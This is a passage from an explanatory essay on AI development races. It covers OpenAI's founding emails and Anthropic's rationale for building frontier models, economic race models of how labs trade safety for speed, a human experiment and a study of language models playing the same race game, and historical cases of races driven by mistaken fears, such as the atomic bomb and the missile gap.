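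Amodei complains about delay too, and thinks regulators could arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in two months instead of nine. But he says the risks are the only thing standing between humanity and a future in which "everything goes right". He and Andreessen disagree mainly about control. Andreessen sees the size of the benefits as a reason not to slow down, while Amodei also sees it as a reason to work on the risks, because a catastrophe would destroy the benefits as well.

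A rough calculation shows why control matters so much here. The 62 million people who die each year are around 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day of its release. A year's delay would then result in 62 million deaths. The delay would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the probability that AI kills everyone by more than 0.8 percentage points. A delay that didn't make AI safer would only add deaths, so people who ask for one ought to explain how they will use the time.

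### How fear and confidence founded OpenAI

When OpenAI began, its founders feared both AI and a rival, Google, but were confident that they would do better. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces two of the emails from Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

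Fear of Google then shaped practical decisions. Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and told Brockman in the same email to offer recruits more money. Three days earlier he had said it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. That may be sensible for a car company, but in a field where haste is itself a danger, overestimating a rival also adds to the risk by encouraging developers to rush.

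OpenAI's founders also heard early on that their plan might backfire. In January 2016, someone warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed.

By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and losing confidence in one another. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, which he feared from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They said it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.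 They admitted that they hadn't seriously considered the implications of success, because it had seemed "so hubristic" to do so.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He left the board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI. His lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the non-profit mission. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so it didn't address the central questions of the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

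Private emails from the time are better evidence of motive than later interviews, but Altman was writing to a possible funder who was already worried about AI and Google, so he had reason to stress both. The lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it also determined which emails became public. The emails show that the founders used the argument to persuade each other and that it affected how much money they sought and what they paid, but they can't show how much ambition lay behind the argument.

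### Would AI be safer in careful hands?

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives a related but less confident reason for building frontier models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that AI might have as much impact as the industrial and scientific revolutions and that the company isn't confident this will go well. It justifies building powerful models by arguing that some safety problems appear only in such models, so researchers need access to them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* still says that the company must quickly and dramatically improve its preparedness, including its ability to prevent theft and misuse of its models and to stop them from causing harm on their own.

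Altman's 2015 argument was about who builds advanced AI first. Anthropic's argument could hold even if the company never leads, as long as it stays close enough to the frontier to learn something useful and other labs adopt what it learns. But staying close costs billions of dollars, which a company has to raise by selling capable models, so in practice both arguments lead companies to build quickly.

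Either company's entry makes the world safer only if several things are true. Somebody else would have to build the technology about as soon anyway. The newcomer must be more careful, and must stay so when it needs money or falls behind, which is harder if its safety policy lets it match the competition. It must also replace a less careful developer or change how that developer behaves. Finally, its arrival must not make everyone else hurry, an effect that researchers have studied in detail using race models.

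OpenAI's record on the last condition is poor. Its founders wanted to protect the world from a reckless race led by Google, yet their company's release of ChatGPT set off Google's code red. Google might have hurried eventually without OpenAI, but probably not so soon.

Some invented numbers show how easily the benefit can disappear. Suppose that Google alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful newcomer 10%. If only the first lab to finish matters, and each is equally likely to be first, the newcomer's entry lowers the risk to 15%. If competition makes both labs hurry, adding five percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is back at 20%. If both labs finish, and each system is a separate danger, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, even if neither lab hurries.

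The argument for starting a safer lab gets worse as more people accept it. Five founders can each believe that their own lab is the safest, but at least four of them are wrong. Each new lab also gives the next founder better evidence that somebody will build the technology anyway. If the founders feared a 20% chance of catastrophe from Google, and each started a lab with an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one of their labs would cause a catastrophe is 41%, about twice the risk they feared from Google.

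## How fear of falling behind changes safety choices in a race

A safer lab does little good if its arrival makes every other lab hurry. Economists can use formal models to work out when that happens and how much safety the racers give up. They have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is one of several recent papers that extend this work to AI, where a disaster can hurt the losers as well as the winner. These models include the racers' beliefs about how close a rival is and how bad its victory would be, but not their feelings. Fear of falling behind can still matter because it can change both beliefs.

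### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

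Every team values the possible outcomes in the same way:

- Its own safe AI is worth 1.
- A rival's safe AI is worth 1 − e.
- A disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it.

The number e measures enmity, which is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

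Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because a disaster would leave it with nothing, but if it is too slow the second team will overtake it. Armstrong and his co-authors state the solution very briefly. It follows from the payoffs in four steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing safety just below s − D.
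2. Overtaking is then worth about s − D to the second team, which is the probability that its AI works.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team values that outcome at 1 − e.
4. Overtaking is better if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. This is the paper's result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches the same formula as a special case of a more general model.

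Suppose the lead is D = 0.2. If e = 0.25, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.8 without giving the second team a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 20%. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.6. That would be worth 0.6 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.8 × 0.75). If e = 0.5, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The teams are just as capable as before and still want to avoid a disaster, but the leader has halved its safety because the second team now minds losing more.

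These steps use only the second team's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, e, but the leader's own dislike of its rivals makes no difference because it expects to win. A leading lab could therefore take more precautions and still expect to win if it made its victory less frightening to the labs behind it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

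### How talk of a race changes the numbers

Describing a rival's victory as ruinous raises enmity (e). Elon Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, for example, implies an e close to 1. If the second-place team fears the leader that much, a leader with D = 0.2 can maintain safety of only 0.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can also be high because the technology would give the winner an enormous advantage. Claims that AI will be all-powerful can therefore make a race more dangerous even if nobody thinks the rival is evil.

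A speaker who exaggerates a rival's progress changes the lead, D, that people perceive. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, but alarming reports convince it that its lead is only 0.1. If the enmity, e, is 0.5, it will cut its safety from 0.4 to 0.2, although it would have won anyway. Errors about D and e multiply. A leader that correctly believes D = 0.2 and e = 0.25 chooses safety of 0.8, but if it comes to believe that its lead is half as large and the enmity twice as great, it chooses 0.2.

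Exaggeration doesn't always have this effect. In Armstrong's model, a team that thinks the leader is out of reach has no reason to cut corners, because doing so wouldn't help it win. Telling a leader that its rivals are close behind is therefore more dangerous than telling a laggard that the leader is far ahead. This may not hold for bitter rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. According to a summary by Emery-Xu's team, the paper finds that a larger gap between rivals makes the race safer when enmity is low but riskier when enmity is high.

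Fear of the technology can lower e. Suppose a team scores its own victory at 100, a rival's safe victory at 50 and a disaster at 0, so that e = 0.5. The team then learns more about what a disaster would involve and rescores it at −100. The rival's victory is now three-quarters of the way from disaster to the team's own victory, so e falls to 0.25. With a lead of 0.2, the level of safety the team can maintain rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Fear of falling behind has the opposite effect on e, so a very frightened team can still be careful if it fears the disaster more than the rival.

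This works best if both sides fear the disaster. Emery-Xu's team found that safety tends to rise as racers expect a disaster to do more harm. They also assumed that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy takes less care when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

### Why more competitors usually add danger

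Adding teams to Armstrong's model usually increases the risk, because the team in second place is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities are spread randomly between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. When e = 1 and everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

As an exception, more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is more likely to be strong enough to take precautions and stay ahead. But with e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when capability matters so much that the risk is already about 5% or less.

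*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

They also find that above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that doom is worth −100 to everyone, and that whoever wins has a 60% chance of causing doom. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. Losing is worth −60, because the loser still suffers from doom but gains nothing if the AGI is safe. Every firm would rather win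 than lose, although all would be better off if nobody built it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that since a catastrophe would affect such firms anyway, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

An executive in this position could sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while continuing to race. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may want common rules because they would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

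In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting access to computing power could therefore improve safety in an industry with many firms but reduce it in one with few.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes slow the whole race by convincingly promising to be careful, because its competitors then face less pressure. Anthropic argues against pausing unilaterally on the assumption that competitors would keep going. In Armstrong's model, too, a leader that chooses more safety than D/e loses. Which view is right depends partly on whether small differences in speed decide who wins, and on whether competitors believe the promise, which they are less likely to do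 if the company has weakened an earlier one.

### When it helps to know where a rival stands

In Armstrong's model, knowing more about rivals often makes a race less safe, even though it might be expected to reduce fear. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. With a wider range of capabilities, who wins depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

| Enmity e | Range of capabilities | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
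|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

*Chance of disaster with two teams*

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because teams that can't tell whether they are ahead don't know whether cutting corners would change the result. Real labs know a good deal about their own capability, so the last two columns are more relevant. Also knowing the rival's capability sometimes raises the risk and sometimes lowers it.

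With e = 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If both sides then learn that the rival is at 0.85, the team cuts its safety to 0.1 because its lead is only 0.05. If the rival turns out to be at 0.4, the team can choose complete safety. Accurate information therefore makes a race safer when it reveals a large gap and more dangerous when it reveals a small one.

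Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to Armstrong's model. In the original, the team with the higher score always wins, but in their version it only has a better chance. How much better depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 in the final score gives a 55% chance of winning if m = 1, 73% if m = 5 and 98% if m = 20. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because giving up a little safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

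Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. In the main example, where e = 0.9, a race in which both sides know each other's capabilities is safer than one in which each knows only its own if m is below about 6, and more dangerous if m is above that. Openness is therefore most useful early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and most risky when both sides can see that the race is nearly over.

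Racers act on how decisive they think the race is, and hype can change that belief. A lab that hears the next model will settle everything may cut corners for an advantage that turns out to be temporary, even if it is no more hostile to its rivals than before. Emery-Xu's team warns that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase risk for this reason.

The researchers use historical cases to illustrate the effects of information. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and no rival raced to match a programme whose progress it couldn't see. But secrecy also allowed the United States to overestimate the Soviet missile force around the time of Sputnik. These cases show that each effect can occur, but not how often, because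 the researchers chose them to fit the model.

### When rivals might slow down together

In the models so far, each side chooses its level of safety once, but AI companies release new systems every few months and can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits permanently.

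Suppose two firms' profits each grow by about 20% a year if both race, and by 10% if both keep to the pace of safety research. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, both firms do better by racing unless that risk is above roughly 10%. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so firms could prefer to race at a level of risk the public would find appalling.

At low levels of risk, racing is the only stable outcome. At high levels, racing is no longer stable, and firms that care only about profit hold back. At levels in between, both racing and holding back are stable, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A firm that expects its rival to race will race too, which confirms any suspicion the rival had about it. A frame could matter most in this middle range, because it could change the outcome without changing anyone's view of the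 technology.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can advance in private, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress transparency about the AI models companies use internally, whereas Armstrong's model suggests that transparency can be harmful between close rivals. They reach different conclusions because Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can use information about each other to reward restraint, while Armstrong's teams choose once and can use it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Repeated choice seems closer to the present AI industry, unless a lab believes the next AI model will end the race.

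### What people did in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a simple version of such a race. Participants played online in pairs, each representing a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose a Safe or an Unsafe move without knowing the other's choice. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps.

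Unsafe moves also earned more points. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, if the maximum was 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback.

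Even with a maximum setback risk of 90%, players could gain by being slightly less safe than their rival. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, and would average about 99 points. But if both always chose Unsafe, they would average only 7 points each. With a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe would average 61 points each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

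Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed:

- They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In the main analysis, which covered the second round onwards, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups.
- They expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. It did not.

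The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model had predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and its difference from each of the other groups was barely statistically significant. People therefore responded a little to a very large change in risk, but not detectably to the change from 60% to 90%.

The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, which the researchers ran after their registered predictions had failed. The best predictor of an Unsafe move was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the version of the analysis. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, though this link was weaker.

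The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about 26%, which was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out the player's first move, the effect was slightly smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe.

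Even the 26% applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the reverse, that those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from habit, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

The type of analysis the researchers had preregistered also gave weaker results. It allowed for some pairs being generally less safe than others, and neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor the player's position (p = 0.064) quite reached significance. The evidence is still stronger for the rival's move than for position, but some of the move's apparent effect may come from differences between pairs.

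Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the effect of position to "fear of falling behind", but they didn't measure fear or any other emotion. People who saw second place as a loss may have gambled to avoid it. Others may have been retaliating or calculating their payoffs. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could earn more by choosing Unsafe without facing any danger, and had reason to choose it even without fear.

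The experiment can't show that competition itself makes people act less safely, because every participant had a rival. Researchers would need a comparison group that developed the technology alone. They would also need to measure or change participants' fear to tell whether it affects these choices.

### How language models played the same game

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people in simulations of races. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, tested how well this works by giving seven models the same two-player game.

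People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. GPT-5-nano did so in 17%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 22% and Claude Opus 5 in 33%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%.

Players with similar averages could still behave differently. An algorithm sorted all the players' sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. The human participants' sequences covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's all fell into two and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none. In a statistical analysis, the strongest predictor of each move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

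Pham and colleagues also tried races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano roughly fit the idea that falling behind encourages risk, choosing Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. But when its instructions described a company executive who was very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position. A simulation could therefore show that falling behind makes developers either reckless or careful, depending on the model and a sentence in its instructions.

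The researchers checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story could raise its share of Unsafe moves from none to about a third. Because the model kept track of the race so poorly, it may have been reacting to familiar words rather than showing a framing effect. The check covered only this model, so it is unclear how well the other seven understood the game.

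### Which assumptions matter most

The danger in these models depends heavily on the assumption that one winner takes everything. If second place is nearly as good as first, e is close to zero and even a small lead allows complete safety. Ordinary product launches seem to have a fairly low e, since several AI companies currently sell competing models and a company that falls behind can catch up with its next release. The assumption fits better if one lab's AI could improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. Because nobody knows whether this will happen, people who insist on it also influence how dangerously others race.

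How much speed a team gives up for safety matters just as much. In Armstrong's model, a team loses one unit of speed for every unit of safety it adds. If it lost only half a unit, the second team would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the leader could maintain a safety level of 2D/e. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, the same as if enmity were halved. Safety methods that slow teams down less can therefore help even if rivals trust each other no more than before. Some precautions may not slow a team down, because customers want them too. The trade-off is greatest for precautions against rare disasters that customers never see.

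The models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone, whereas a setback in the human experiment hurt only the player who suffered it. In a race run only once, shared harm can make teams less careful. Suppose a failure by the leader left the second team no worse off than an ordinary defeat. Letting the leader win would then be worth 1 − e to the second team however careless the leader was, and the leader could raise its safety to 1 − e + D. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, that is 0.7, compared with 0.4 when harm is shared. Shared harm has this effect because a team that expects its rival to endanger everyone has less to lose by taking the risk itself. For the same reason, firms in Bueno de Mesquita's model keep racing when they expect AGI to do them harm.

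In Fudenberg and Koh's model, shared harm has the opposite effect, because it gives two firms that can observe and respond to each other a common reason to slow down. The human experiment can't show which effect is stronger, since its players had nothing to fear from a rival's setback. A version in which one player's failure wiped out both players' earnings would much more closely resemble the danger AI developers describe.

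## Technology races begun or sped up by a mistaken fear

In Armstrong's race model, a leader that overestimates how close its rival is gives up safety unnecessarily. Governments have made similar mistakes with real technologies. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because its scientists feared that Germany would build one first, although Germany had dropped the idea by the end of 1942. Around 1960, fear of a Soviet lead in missiles encouraged an American build-up, even though the Soviet Union had almost no missiles that could reach the United States. In the 1980s, the American and British governments funded large computing programmes of their own, partly in response to a Japanese computer project that disappointed even its sponsors.

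Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, uses the races to build the atomic bomb and nuclear missiles to warn people who work on AI. He worries that well-meaning experts will one day support a national sprint to build AGI because they believe a rival has started one, and he asks them to check first that the rival really has.

### Germany's abandoned bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. German scientists had split the uranium atom only eight months earlier. Leo Szilard, the physicist behind the letter, was one of several scientists who feared a Nazi bomb. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that they were European émigrés of Jewish descent, which largely explained their fear.

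Einstein (1939) had little direct evidence of a German bomb programme. He told Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where researchers were repeating American experiments. Germany could have had a bomb programme, or it could have only been keeping its options open.

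The letter asked mainly for contact between the government and physicists, and for money and equipment to speed up experiments, which was much less than the Manhattan Project that Belfield says it called for. The government's first grant was $6,000. Roosevelt approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. Fear of Germany brought the idea to Roosevelt's attention, but evidence that a bomb would work was a major reason it was funded.

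Germany considered a crash programme of its own. According to Belfield, Hitler decided against one in June 1942 because Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* says only that the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme, so Germany dropped out just as the American effort was becoming large.

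The Allies didn't know how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb and had to piece together fragments from many sources. Preston (2017) argues that this uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove them to spy on German research, obstruct it and try to build a bomb first. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos to investigate. In November 1944 it seized papers in Strasbourg that showed the Germans were far behind. Preston thinks the uncertainty lasted until shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945.

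Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, was unhappy about working on the bomb. He carried on, according to his account reproduced in *Joseph Rotblat*, because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up, he resigned. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds after the German threat had gone. Belfield adds that officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he revealed his reasons, in case others followed him.

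News that the German threat was gone reached Los Alamos about seven months before the first bomb test in July 1945. It led one scientist, Rotblat, to leave, but almost everyone else stayed. In 1985 he recalled that the reason he heard most often for staying was scientific curiosity. Some colleagues worried about their careers, and others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. That might have been a good reason to continue, but it was not why most of the scientists had joined.

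### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground and prevent retaliation.

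In November, the secret Gaither report added to the alarm. It had begun as part of a study of fallout shelters and ended up with more than ninety contributors, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. According to the department's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting*, the report said that the Soviets might be able to attack with 100 ICBMs by late 1959. It also warned that American bombers were vulnerable to surprise attack when they were not on alert. Soviet bombers could attack airfields too, so this danger existed whether or not the missile forecast was right.

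The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. He later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The bluff may have gained him some influence for a while, but it also helped speed up the American programme.

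There were signs by then that the Soviet programme was small. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, describes a panel of outside experts that had expected the Soviets to conduct 20 to 30 ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By August 1959 there had been only 15, and the panel concluded that the Soviets were not rushing. In the spring of 1960, analysts examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the main test range. CIA officers also calculated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

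The Air Force thought American intelligence was missing the evidence. This was possible because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The Soviets were also still testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so most analysts assumed they would deploy it widely. The analysts did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few, because the missile was huge and crews couldn't keep it fuelled for long.

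The table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers different parts of the American government expected. The figures come from Parkinson and Potter, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Later analysis put the real numbers at 4 in mid-1961 and 91 in mid-1963.

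| Estimate made in | Launchers in | CIA or main estimate | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | mid-1961 (main figure is for September) | 10–25 | no dissent | about 50 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
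| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | no dissent | about 250 |

The Army and Navy came closest, but even their 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was about twelve times too high. The Air Force was furthest off. It lowered its figures as evidence arrived but still expected more missiles than anyone else.

Better evidence came from satellites and a spy. The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when a plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites was shot down, but the first usable satellite pictures of the country came back that August. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax. Satellite photographs that summer showed actual missile complexes, and in September intelligence agencies cut their main estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

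Belfield writes that a 1961 estimate found exactly four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones, following the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND. The declassified estimates from that year don't give the figure of four, which analysts settled on later. The American figure is about right. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* lists 36 Atlas and 6 Titan missiles at the end of the 1961 fiscal year. The United States also had 80 missiles on submarines and 1,720 bombers.

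### Who gained from the alarm

The Air Force had a stake in estimates of Soviet missile strength, since it operated American ICBMs and a larger Soviet force would justify buying more of them. Democrats could use the supposed missile gap to attack the Republican administration. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy, their presidential candidate, said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The official estimates he had received were also too high. The Arms Control Association says that the Air Force benefited institutionally and the Democrats politically, but that the motives of both are hard to establish.

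The services that dissented had interests too. Parkinson and Potter say that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported "the short-term interests of the individual services". The Navy, for example, wanted money for Polaris missile submarines, and a lower estimate of the Soviet ICBM force weakened the Air Force's competing claim. An adviser with something to gain can still be right, so it is more useful to look for the evidence each forecaster would expect, such as construction workers and test launches, than to ask who benefits from the forecast.

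Republicans could not easily answer Kennedy in public because, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, doing so would have revealed what American spies could see. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates definitive proof of Soviet weakness to a satellite mission in late 1961, after the election. The Park Service account therefore goes too far in saying that espionage and U-2 photographs had proved it before the election.

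Belfield argues that secrecy sustained the myth and that officials sidelined Army and Navy doubts. Secrecy did limit what voters could learn before the election, but the dissents were on record for officials to read, and the correction soon became public. Four days after the September 1961 estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, reported its main finding in The Washington Post. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech that let the Soviets know the Americans had seen through their bluff. Belfield suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. Correcting a mistaken fear can therefore be dangerous if the rival had relied on it for protection.

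### Why the build-up continued

By September 1961 the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in ICBMs, yet Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recommended having 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, 600 of which the government had already ordered. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser who analysed the plan, told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and his colleagues thought 500 or 600 would be enough. They thought fewer missiles could deter an attack, and there were fewer Soviet missiles to target than the United States had believed.

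McNamara gave military reasons for the larger number. He wanted enough weapons to survive a Soviet attack, strike back at Soviet forces and still be able to destroy Soviet cities. He also had to plan for 1967, and nobody knew how many missiles the Soviets would have by then. His calculations allowed for between 400 and 1,100 protected Soviet ICBM sites. When planners size a force for what a rival might build in six years, new information about what the rival has today matters less.

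Politics also mattered. Kaysen said that McNamara had to consider the campaign statements of Kennedy and other Democrats, as well as an Air Force that rejected the new estimates and wanted many more missiles. Taylor, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, reported that most of the advisers reviewing the budget thought McNamara's forces exceeded what "can be justified on purely military grounds". Kennedy's campaign had helped to create a belief among Americans that security required ever more missiles, and Taylor warned him in the same memo that even McNamara's forces might look small to people who held it.

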